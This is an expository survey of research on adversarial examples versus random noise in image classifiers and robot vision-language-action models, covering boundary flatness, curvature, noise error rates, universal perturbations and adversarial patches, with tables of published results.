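Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, criticised the curvature formulas in this earlier work because they came without derivations and differed from paper to paper. They derived their own formula and applied it to a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images. Curvature was again much larger in adversarial subspaces than in random ones, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

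### How much does a little freedom help an attacker?

If an attacker can use 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, then under the rule a perturbation ten times the adversarial length is enough, compared with about 388 times for a typical random direction on ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues describe this kind of noise as overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial, but it removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against random noise.

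Noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation may or may not be visible, depending on the network. If the smallest perturbation averages a tenth of a grey level per pixel, nobody would notice one ten times as large. The ostrich perturbations of 2013 averaged nearly two grey levels, and random-looking noise ten times as large, at almost twenty grey levels, would be easy to see.

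Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" placed at random positions and sizes. It had one dimension for every 228 dimensions of the image. Adding a mixture of these words, too faint to see, changed the label. The example illustrates the rule but is a weak test of it, because the subspace was not truly random.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the rule more independently in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. They ran PGD inside random m-dimensional subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and recorded how often it succeeded at each budget ε. With an L2 budget, the success curves for different values of m nearly coincided when plotted against ε × √(m/d). The rule therefore predicts how often attacks succeed across a dataset, as well as the average length they need.

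For an L∞ budget, success depended on ε × m/d, so an attacker who can change only 1% of the pixel values needs a budget 100 times as large, compared with ten times for an L2 budget. On a linear classifier, the effect of an L∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and 1% of the pixel values hold about 1% of that sum. The effect of an L2 attack depends on the square root of the sum of squared weights, so 1% of the pixel values give a tenth of the full effect. A hundredfold increase from an L∞ budget of 4/255 would exceed the whole range from black to white. Restricting which pixels an attacker can change therefore protects much better when the change to each pixel is also limited.

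An attacker who chooses the subspace can do better than these figures. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) studies this case and measures a subspace by its fooling rate, the share of test images that an attacker can push across the boundary by moving a distance ε within the subspace. Even a single well-chosen dimension can be useful, as with universal perturbations, where one pattern fools the network on many images.

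### Pockets or broad regions?

These results also bear on the conjecture that adversarial examples sit in small pockets scattered through the input space. Tabacof and Valle noted that the answer has practical consequences, because errors in isolated points or very thin pockets would be much less worrying than errors in large, compact regions. Several tests can separate the two pictures:

| Test | If errors form small, separate pockets | If errors form broad regions |
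|---|---|---|
| Search a random subspace | Usually no error nearby | An error at about √(d/m) × r |
| Go further in the adversarial direction | The wrong label soon disappears | The wrong label persists |
| Add noise to an adversarial example | The wrong label disappears once the noise is longer than the pocket is wide | The wrong label often survives |
| Look for a path to real images of the wrong class | Every path leaves the class | Some path stays inside it |

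The results for random subspaces are strong evidence against small pockets of error. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions to hit a round pocket at distance r, the pocket's radius would typically have to be about 200 times r. Many scattered pockets could still put an error in every subspace, but the distance to that error would depend on how densely the pockets were packed, and there is no reason for it to follow √(d/m) to within a few per cent on four networks.

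The other part of the conjecture, that adversarial examples have low probability, is unaffected, because noise rarely reaches even a flat boundary close to the image.

The rule gives little information about how deep the region of errors is, since the search stops at the first error. A thin, flat sheet of errors would give the same ratios as a region that continues indefinitely. Goodfellow and colleagues examined depth directly by moving an MNIST image of a 4 progressively further along the fast gradient sign direction. The class scores changed almost linearly with step size, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of steps. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. But they plotted only one image, and after a large enough step it no longer looks like a digit, so it has no correct label.

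They also argued from the transfer of adversarial examples between models. If errors occurred only at very precise locations, there would be no reason for two networks to share them, let alone give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled the same adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added noise to each image 100 times at every noise level, and counted how often the classifier still gave the wrong label. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original distortion to make all the adversarial images lose their wrong labels, especially with OverFeat on ImageNet. The original images were even more stable. The noisy copies of each OverFeat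 adversarial image tended to behave alike, with nearly all keeping the wrong label or nearly all losing it.

This is good evidence about width but weaker evidence about depth. If a round pocket of errors still contains an image after noise of a given length is added, the pocket's radius must be at least that length. But OverFeat's input has 146,523 dimensions, so noise moves the image towards or away from a flat boundary by only about 1/383 of the noise's length. A sheet of errors much thinner than that length would therefore pass the same test.

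In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions lead to an error. They found an average of 44 for a fully connected MNIST network with an L2 budget of 5, of which 25 also fooled a second network. Random perturbations of the same length within the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the counts were 15 and 2. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images tested on an ImageNet network.

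These counts depend partly on the attacker's budget. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a linear approximation allows up to (ε/r)² perpendicular directions, where ε is the budget and r is the distance to the boundary. An attacker whose budget is ten times that distance would have about 100 directions even against one flat boundary. Paiton and colleagues also found a flaw in the method, which is that Tramèr and colleagues clipped the pixel values to the valid range after constructing the directions, and this changed the angles. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular.

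Paiton and colleagues avoided this by building the pixel limits into the search. They found the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, stopping after 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. On an ordinarily trained network, perturbations of length 0.25 reduced accuracy to about 2% in the first direction and about 10% in the tenth. The boundary also stayed close in random directions between the ones they found, though they measured only those that reached the boundary within the valid pixel range (at least 40% for this network).

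They take this as evidence refuting the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. It is also evidence against the simplest linear model, in which the boundaries are flat. Once the attacker has used the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary, every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. A linear classifier with ten classes therefore allows at most nine directions in a search like this one. Fifty nearby errors require a boundary that bends around the image in the directions an attacker would choose. Random noise can meet an almost flat boundary at the same image because only about an eighth of its length lies in a 50-dimensional subspace.

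In a 2017 study, Fawzi and colleagues tested whether each class's region is connected. They tried to link pairs of inputs with the same label by a path that stayed within the class, pulling the midpoint back into the class whenever a straight line left it. They succeeded for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs and for all 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example, such as a photograph of something else altered so that the network called it a puma. The adversarial examples were therefore in the same region as real images of the class. However, the algorithm checked each path only at sampled points, so it could have missed a thin gap.

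Connected regions can still have complicated shapes. Fawzi and colleagues found that a blend of two images from the same class kept the class label about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually lost it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) links every pair of correctly classified test images of ships by straight segments that stay inside the "ship" region, sometimes passing through other ship images. It cites the region's shape as one reason not to rely on flat approximations of the boundary.

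## How large is the gap in trained networks?

If the decision boundary is flat, random noise ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation should almost never change a CIFAR-10 network's answer. Sutton and colleagues tested this on trained networks by attacking each image and then adding noise scaled to the length of the attack. Noise was far weaker than the attack, but noise ten times as long as the attack changed many more answers than it would if the boundary were flat.

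### Two thousand random draws per image

The small images came from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and six classes of German traffic signs. Sutton and colleagues split each dataset into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a separate convolutional network to tell each pair apart. For ImageNet, they used two pre-trained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, and 20,480 photographs.

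Their attack computed the input gradient once and moved the image along it, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 5. For each image, they found the shortest length that changed the network's answer, then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length. Because the images had so many dimensions, almost every perturbation was nearly as long as the radius. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed the answer.

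The table gives their results on test images. The last three columns show shares of the images that the attack had already fooled. For the three smaller datasets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Fooled by the attack | Changed by noise, 2 × attack length | 5 × | 10 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
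| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The pairs varied widely around the medians. At ten times the attack's length, noise changed the answer on 4.7% of the vulnerable deer and horse images and 58.8% of the vulnerable dog and truck images.

These percentages are also much higher than error rates under noise, because an image counts if even one of its 2,000 noise draws changes the answer. Sutton and colleagues show two examples with noise at ten times the attack's length. The answer changed in 83 of the 2,000 draws (4.15%) for a picture of a cat, but in only 4 (0.2%) for an aeroplane. If every CIFAR-10 image that counted were like the aeroplane, the average error rate over all the vulnerable images would be about 0.08%, or about 1.7% if they were all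 like the cat.

The noise on the cat was also very heavy. The attack had a length of 1.94, and the noise was ten times as long, at 19.4, equivalent to σ = 0.35. Some pixel values moved by more than the full range from black to white, because the experiment did not clip them. The network still recognised the cat in about 96% of the draws.

### Why did noise change so many answers at ten times the length?

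If the boundary were flat, each noise draw at ten times the boundary distance would have about a one in 70 million chance of changing the answer for a CIFAR-10 image. With 2,000 draws per image, the answer should change for roughly 0.003% of images, but in the experiment it changed for 41%. For the traffic signs, the predicted share is about 0.02% and the observed share was 36%. For ImageNet, the predicted share is effectively zero and the observed shares were 1.4% and 2.5%.

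Fashion-MNIST is harder to judge, because Sutton and colleagues copied each grey value into three colour channels. If the boundary is flat, 99% of the vulnerable images should change class when noise is added to each image as 784 numbers, but only 0.1% should when noise is added to the three copies separately.

The most likely reason for the excess is that the attacks were longer than necessary. The prediction assumes that the attack's length equals the distance to the boundary, but the attack searched along only one line. Sutton and colleagues describe its length as an upper bound on the distance.

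A fairly small overestimate would be enough. If each draw of noise has a 0.035% chance of changing an image's classification, the classification has an even chance of changing at least once in 2,000 draws. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions and noise at ten times the attack's length, each draw has that chance when the distance to the boundary is 0.61 times the attack's length. The CIFAR-10 result therefore fits a flat boundary if about four in ten attacks were at least 1.6 times as long as necessary. To explain the results for shorter noise, about 2.6% of attacks would have to be more than 3.3 times as long as necessary, and about 0.17% more than 8 times. These proportions are plausible for a search that computes the gradient only once.

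There is also direct evidence that the attack missed closer errors:

- Even at one times the attack's length, noise changed the answer on a few images, including 1.84% of the vulnerable test images for one pair of traffic signs. None of these draws was longer than the attack, so the attack cannot have found the nearest error.
- The attack failed on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images and 47% of Fashion-MNIST test images, although it could move them by up to 5. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested by Salvatore and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255, which allows a length of at most 1.7.
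- The lengths that the attack tried were about 0.02 apart. An image only 0.002 from the boundary would therefore have a recorded distance of 0.02, ten times too long.

Another possible reason is that the boundary bends towards the image. A gentle bend would be enough, since a boundary shaped like a sphere around the image, with a radius about 130 times the boundary distance, would produce the overestimate of 1.6.

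But the experiments of Fawzi and colleagues with random subspaces are evidence against curvature. When they limited their search to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it also travelled about ten times the boundary distance. A bend of that size would have shortened the path to about 0.8 times the length that the flat rule predicts, but they measured 1.10 times. They used a different network and a better search, so this does not rule out curvature in the networks of Sutton and colleagues, but overlong attacks are the better explanation.

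Several nearby boundaries would also give noise more chances to change an image's classification, but not nearly enough. Each image would need about 24,000 separate flat boundaries at the attack's distance for noise to have an even chance of changing its classification. A space of 3,072 dimensions has room for only 6,144 that are perpendicular or parallel to one another.

Sutton and colleagues do not try to reconcile the 41% with their bound. They call the networks "almost universally insensitive to random perturbations", which fits the results at twice and five times the attack's length much better than those at ten times. They conclude that the boundary comes close to an image in only one or a few directions. They also suggest that noise had so little effect on ImageNet because its images have many more dimensions. The flat-boundary calculation supports this explanation. On ImageNet, an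 attack would have to be about 11 times too long, rather than 1.6, before noise at ten times its length had an even chance of changing the answer.

### One pattern for many images

An attacker normally computes a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change a network's answer on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training photographs and adds the current pattern to each one. If the label does not change, the algorithm finds the shortest extra step to the boundary and adds it to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeds a chosen length, the algorithm shrinks it back to that length.

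They set the limit at an L2 length of 2,000 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is 7.8 on the scale of 0 to 1, or an average change of about five grey levels per pixel value. They then compared the pattern with random vectors of exactly the same length on CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet:

| Perturbation, all of length 2,000 | ImageNet photographs whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Universal pattern | 85% |
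| Random vector in a chosen 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Random vector in the whole input space | 10% |

This comparison is easier to interpret than the one with 2,000 draws because it matches the lengths of the perturbations and measures the share of images whose labels change, rather than whether the worst of many draws succeeds. However, a label change is not always a new error, since the network may have misclassified the original image.

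Going by the distances that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report, the universal pattern and the random vectors were both about 40 times as long as a typical perturbation made for one image. The random vectors still changed only one label in ten, and most of the photographs whose labels changed were probably much closer to the boundary than usual. To change the label of a typical photograph, a random vector would have to be about ten times longer still.

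Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, the best universal pattern would need to be about as long as random noise. Because a much shorter pattern worked, the boundaries must share some directions. To find these directions, the researchers collected the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs and computed the 100 directions that best captured the whole collection. A random mixture of these directions changed the labels of 38% of new photographs, almost four times as many as ordinary noise did, because the directions were chosen using knowledge of the network.

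Researchers also use noise of equal size as a control outside image classification. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) examined networks that predict how the human brain responds to pictures. Very small adversarial perturbations sharply shifted the standard networks' predictions, while random noise had minimal effect.

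### When noise does serious harm

Strong enough noise can greatly reduce a network's performance, as the heaviest noise in the 2013 MNIST experiments did. More recent examples come from vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a carton of juice in a basket.

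In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on four groups of LIBERO tasks. Gaussian noise with σ = 30 caused 48% of attempts to fail on average. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused 85% to fail. An adversarial patch (a small area of the image that an attacker can fill with anything) caused 75% of attempts to fail when placed among the objects and 100% when placed on the robot's arm.

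The sizes of the noise and the patches are not comparable, so these figures don't establish that noise is nearly as dangerous as an attack. Yan and colleagues give no common norm for the two. If σ = 30 is on the scale of 0 to 255 and the noise is added to a 224 × 224 image, its L2 length is about 46. If the salt-and-pepper setting of 0.02 means that 2% of the pixels turn black or white, the length of that noise is roughly 27 to 39. But the camera images start at 768 × 768, and resizing would partly average out any noise added beforehand. A patch can completely change the pixels it covers but leaves most of the picture unchanged, so its area matters more than its L2 length.

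Salt-and-pepper noise probably did more harm than Gaussian noise despite having a smaller L2 length. If the decision boundary were flat and the model's weights were spread over many pixels, both kinds of noise would do about equal harm at the same L2 length. Yan and colleagues suggest that isolated, abrupt changes disturb the model's visual features more than smoothly distributed noise does. They cite speckle noise as a second example, with a failure rate of 83.3%, but their table gives 53.81%, which is close to the Gaussian figure.

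The table also has no failure rate for unaltered images, so some of the 48% may have nothing to do with noise. Under Gaussian noise, failures ranged from 19% in one group of tasks to 87% in another. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) reports that OpenVLA failed three of six attempts without any perturbation in the group where Yan and colleagues recorded 87%. With PGD at 8/255, it failed all six. Six attempts are too few for a precise rate, but they show that some failures occur without noise. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), another study of these models, reports an average failure rate of 24% under random noise and almost complete failure in some groups under attacks with a budget of 4/255.

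Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, give both the baseline and the sizes. They ran three newer models through 600 attempts per condition. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Model | Unaltered images | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | One-step attack, 8/255 | Ten-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 89.0% | 83.5% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 92.7% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
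| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 14.8% | 65.2% (attack made on DeepThinkVLA) | 0.0% |

Noise with σ = 0.2 is at least six times as long as any perturbation within a budget of 8/255. OpenVLA-OFT and DeepThinkVLA still completed almost as many tasks with the noise as without it, but far fewer under PGD. The noise test could not reliably separate the two models, which were 32 points apart under PGD.

RD-VLA failed both the noise test and the attack test. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the image encoder and in the result that the model's repeated internal calculation settles on. The model repeats this calculation 12 times before each action. To test whether each repetition magnifies the disturbance, they varied the number of repetitions under attack. If the magnification compounded, going from 8 to 12 repetitions should have doubled the effect on the robot's actions, but the effect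 rose by only 0.5%. A large gap between noise and attacks is not guaranteed, because a model can be very sensitive to both.

A weak attack can also hide the gap. If tested with only the one-step attack, OpenVLA-OFT would have seemed almost as robust to attacks as to noise.

Comparing failure rates for robots with error rates for images also needs care, because a task's failure rate can be higher or lower than the error rate for a single image. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 200 control steps per attempt. If the noise changes at every step and has a 0.5% chance each time of causing a bad movement, 63% of full-length attempts will include at least one. But the robot may recover from a single bad movement, so some of those attempts may still succeed.

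A random patch is a better control for an adversarial patch. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) compared the two in the same place, with the same tasks and starting positions. On long tasks, the success rate fell from 91% without a patch to 80% with the random patch and 9% with the adversarial one. On a second group of tasks, the rates were 94%, 95% and 20%. Covering part of the image therefore explains some of the drop on the long tasks, but the content of the adversarial patch explains most of it. The adversarial patch also had a more lasting effect. When the experimenters removed the patches five steps after the robot first went off course, the robot recovered in 36% of the long tasks after an adversarial patch, compared with 96% after a random one.

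Other everyday disturbances can also be harder for these models than ordinary noise. *JevVLA* (October 2026) reports results for a baseline model on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered conditions. The baseline completed 81.6% of 1,601 tasks with sensor noise, compared with 72.7% when the camera had moved and 65.0% when the robot started in a different position.

### What does a fair comparison have to fix?

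The amount of noise that matches an attack in size depends on the norm. An attack that changes every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.7. Gaussian noise with the same L2 length has σ = 0.031. Gaussian noise with the same L∞ norm has a σ of only about 0.0085, because its largest change is nearly four times its standard deviation. Noise that moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random matches the attack in both norms. Both also have to be clipped in the same way, and it is best to measure their lengths after clipping, because clipping usually shortens heavy noise much more than a small attack.

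Experimenters can scale the noise to each image's distance from the boundary, as Sutton and colleagues tried to do, or use one size for every image, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did. Scaling tests the geometry around each image, but any error in the measured distance makes the noise the wrong size. With a single size, the result depends heavily on the few images closest to the boundary. Both methods need a strong attack, because a weak one makes the gap look smaller than it is.

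If a single error counts as a failure, the measured failure rate depends on the number of noise draws. An image with an error rate of 0.1% has a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 draws and an 86% chance in 2,000. Counting failures this way makes the noise test a weak attack, a random search for any perturbation that causes an error. The average error rate over all draws becomes more precise with more draws but does not systematically increase.

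Results at a single perturbation size can also mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting robust accuracy over a range of budgets, using attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Researchers could likewise plot the error rate under noise against the noise's L2 length. For each image, they could then divide the noise length at which 10% of draws cause an error by the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, this ratio should be about 43 for CIFAR-10 and about 300 for ImageNet. A much lower ratio would suggest that the boundary is curved, that there are several boundaries nearby, or that the attack missed the nearest error.

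## Do errors under noise predict adversarial examples?

If the decision boundary near an image is flat, its distance determines how often noise causes an error, so we can estimate the distance from the error rate. Ford and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the nearest errors their attacks found were at about the estimated distances. They concluded that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same underlying problem. In the version published in 2019, they also proposed the error rate under noise as a practical way to evaluate defences.

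### From an error rate to a distance

For a flat boundary at distance r, the error rate under noise is Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives:

r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For 1% it gives −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 a 1% error rate means the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original. If the image had only three pixel values, the typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

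The formula gives these distances for a CIFAR-10 image and noise with σ = 0.1:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Length of the noise as a multiple of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Noise seems weak because, as the last row shows, an attacker can cause an error with a perturbation of length 0.6, while noise nine times as long causes one only once in a billion draws. Errors under noise are still a warning because, as the other rows show, any error rate high enough to notice means the boundary is very close to the image. Reducing the rate from 1% to one in a billion increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.60.

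If the decision boundary is flat, an image with no error within the usual L2 budget of 0.5 would have an error rate below about three in ten million under noise with σ = 0.1, which is too low to measure with a few thousand draws. At σ = 0.25 the corresponding rate is 2.3%, which is easy to measure, but the noise then has an L2 norm of about 14, so the prediction depends on the boundary staying flat much further from the image.

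Ford and colleagues note that ImageNet perturbations with an L2 length below 5 are almost invisible, even when chosen to make the image look as different as possible. To keep errors at least that far from an image, a network with a flat boundary would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ under noise with σ = 0.6.

### How close were the predictions?

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on both datasets, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

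Most results were close to this line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than its performance under noise predicted. Each plotted point was the median of 50 images, which hides some of the variation between images. PGD searched only up to a distance of 1, so the plots cannot test the prediction for images that tolerate noise above about σ = 0.43.

The match is still informative, because even a fairly gentle curve in the boundary would have prevented it. If the boundary were a sphere with a radius of 67, it would curve by about 0.23 over the noise's length of 5.54, which is as much as the predicted distance. The results therefore agree with earlier evidence from Fawzi and colleagues that boundaries are nearly flat in random directions.

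Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the input space. Their two main slices each contain the original image, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. The table also includes a third image, from their appendix. Its predicted distance comes from applying the formula to their error rate.

| Image | Noise level σ | Share of noisy copies in the wrong class | Predicted distance | Distance found by PGD |
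|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda, mislabelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |
| CIFAR-10, appendix example | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

In both main slices, the two errors are in the same connected region, and its edge is nearly straight. The predicted distances are roughly right. The figures for the frog are also inconsistent, since an error rate of 0.21% should give a distance of 0.115. The reported distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, so the published percentage may have a misplaced decimal point.

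PGD can miss the nearest error, which could explain why the frog error it found was further away than predicted, but not why the poodle error was closer. The poodle error could be explained by a boundary that bends away from the image, because noise would cross it less often than a flat boundary at the same distance. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tend to bend this way near real images.

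The panda also had a much closer error. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies should have crossed it. Ford and colleagues do not report how many did, so the prediction could be far off for this example. Measuring the error rate for one wrong class does not rule out a closer error in another.

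In another test, they averaged many noisy copies that the network had mislabelled. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original image, but their average was 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging cancels most of the noise that runs along the decision boundary and keeps the part that points towards it. The errors under noise therefore contained enough information to construct a small adversarial perturbation.

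### What is certain about noisy images?

The distance formula assumes a flat boundary, but a related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for an error set of any shape. Proved in the 1970s, it is similar to the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. Under Gaussian noise, the equivalent of the circle is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Of all error sets that contain a given share of the noisy images, a half-space has the fewest noisy images close to it.

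If μ is the error rate under noise, the theorem gives:

share of noisy images within ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images must be within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% must be within 0.5. For any error set with error rate μ, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. A half-space is the best case because it reaches this limit.

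The theorem limits the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, but it does not limit that distance for the original image. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies every image farther away. About 1% of noise vectors at σ = 0.1 are longer than 5.71, so about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the original image is 5.71 from one. Predicting adversarial examples of clean images from errors under noise therefore depends on the measured shape of the decision boundary.

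To compare real networks with the limit, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. For all five models, the median distance to an error was already close to the largest the theorem allows. A network can therefore become much harder to attack on noisy images only by making fewer errors under noise.

### Two concentric spheres

The same geometry can make a nearly perfect classifier vulnerable on clean data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

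They searched for errors with a version of PGD that kept each point on its own sphere, so its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors were 0.18 away on average, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. When points had fewer than 100 coordinates, the attack stopped finding errors after enough training.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that shows how this happens. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which separates the two spheres perfectly only if it lies between them along all 500 axes. After training on a million points, the ellipsoid was wrong along 325 axes, yet they estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so the mistakes mostly cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the worst axes, so that the mistakes no longer cancel. With 50 million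 training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

They proved that whatever the classifier, the average distance to an error on the inner sphere is at most about:

−Φ⁻¹(error rate) / √n

Here n is the number of coordinates. This is the noise formula with σ = 1/√n, because each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 varies by about that much. An error rate of one in ten million limits the average distance to about 0.23, and doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 10⁻²⁵. Three kinds of network, one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, came close to the limit.

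Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem need not apply to a network's errors on clean images. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a made-up error set for MNIST, a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. This set contained 1% of the test digits, but the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3.

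*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10. It found a half-space that contained 5.2% of test images. Adding every image that an attacker could push into it with a budget of 8/255 raised the share to only 6.3%. A classifier that was wrong only in that half-space would have a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, far above the 75.28% of the best model on RobustBench. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had earlier found error sets that grew to 18.1%, and had concluded that this geometry was not the only reason real classifiers are vulnerable.

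These half-spaces show that a classifier can have an ordinary test error of 5% without having errors close to most photographs. They do not provide a way to train such a classifier, and Prescott and colleagues say that it may not be learnable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the input space, except in trivial cases such as always answering "dog" when 95% of the images are dogs. Photographs may be this concentrated, but the noisy copies of a single image are spread too widely.

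### Do ordinary mistakes occur in the same places?

With photographs, it is hard to say whether a mistake was excusable, because nobody can measure how far a picture of a cat is from the true border between cats and dogs. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided this problem by using computer-generated drawings of curves. A network had to decide whether each curve crossed itself. The program that drew the curves could also calculate the correct answer, so Kindermans and Staats could estimate a curve's distance to the true border by measuring how much they had to adjust its parameters before that answer changed.

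A network trained on 66 million drawings labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. Most of its mistakes were on difficult drawings. Of the drawings the network got wrong, 53% were within the smallest measured distance of the true border, compared with only 6% of all test drawings.

Adversarial examples followed a different pattern. Pixel changes with an L2 length of 0.15, which average less than one grey level, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. These attacks worked on both easy and difficult drawings, including curves with an obvious crossing. When the attacker could change only the curve's parameters, so that the result was still a proper drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The errors that remained under this restriction tended to be on drawings closer than usual to the true border.

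This is a problem for the idea that adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that happen to be nearby. But Ford and colleagues based their prediction on errors under noise, and pixel noise also produces images that the drawing program would never make. To make such images familiar, Kindermans and Staats trained another network on drawings with noise of σ = 0.08. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most remaining errors were near the true border.

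That result fits the formula. With a flat boundary, no perturbation of length 0.15 can change a drawing's label if the network gets fewer than 3% of the noisy copies of that drawing wrong. The noise has a length of 4.8, about 32 times that of the attack. The experiment also suggests why noise training protects some images and not others, a question that Kindermans and Staats thought Ford and colleagues had left open. The drawings that stayed vulnerable were mostly the difficult ones.

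Training with noise may work less well on photographs. The training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and every label was correct. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of the drawings and the length of the attack, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52%. They did not expect the method to keep working as images got larger.

### An MNIST network that breaks the pattern

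The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a clear counterexample to the prediction. Gilmer and colleagues report that the average L2 distance to its nearest errors is 5.0, compared with 1.3 for their ordinary network, though they suspected that 5.0 was somewhat too high. If errors under noise and adversarial examples always went together, this network should also have made fewer errors under noise.

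Ford and colleagues found that it did worse than an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 78.2% compared with 96.9% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, and 27.5% compared with 81.4% under pepper noise, which alters scattered pixels. It did better only when random distortions shifted the pixels around, with 93.2% compared with 89.5%.

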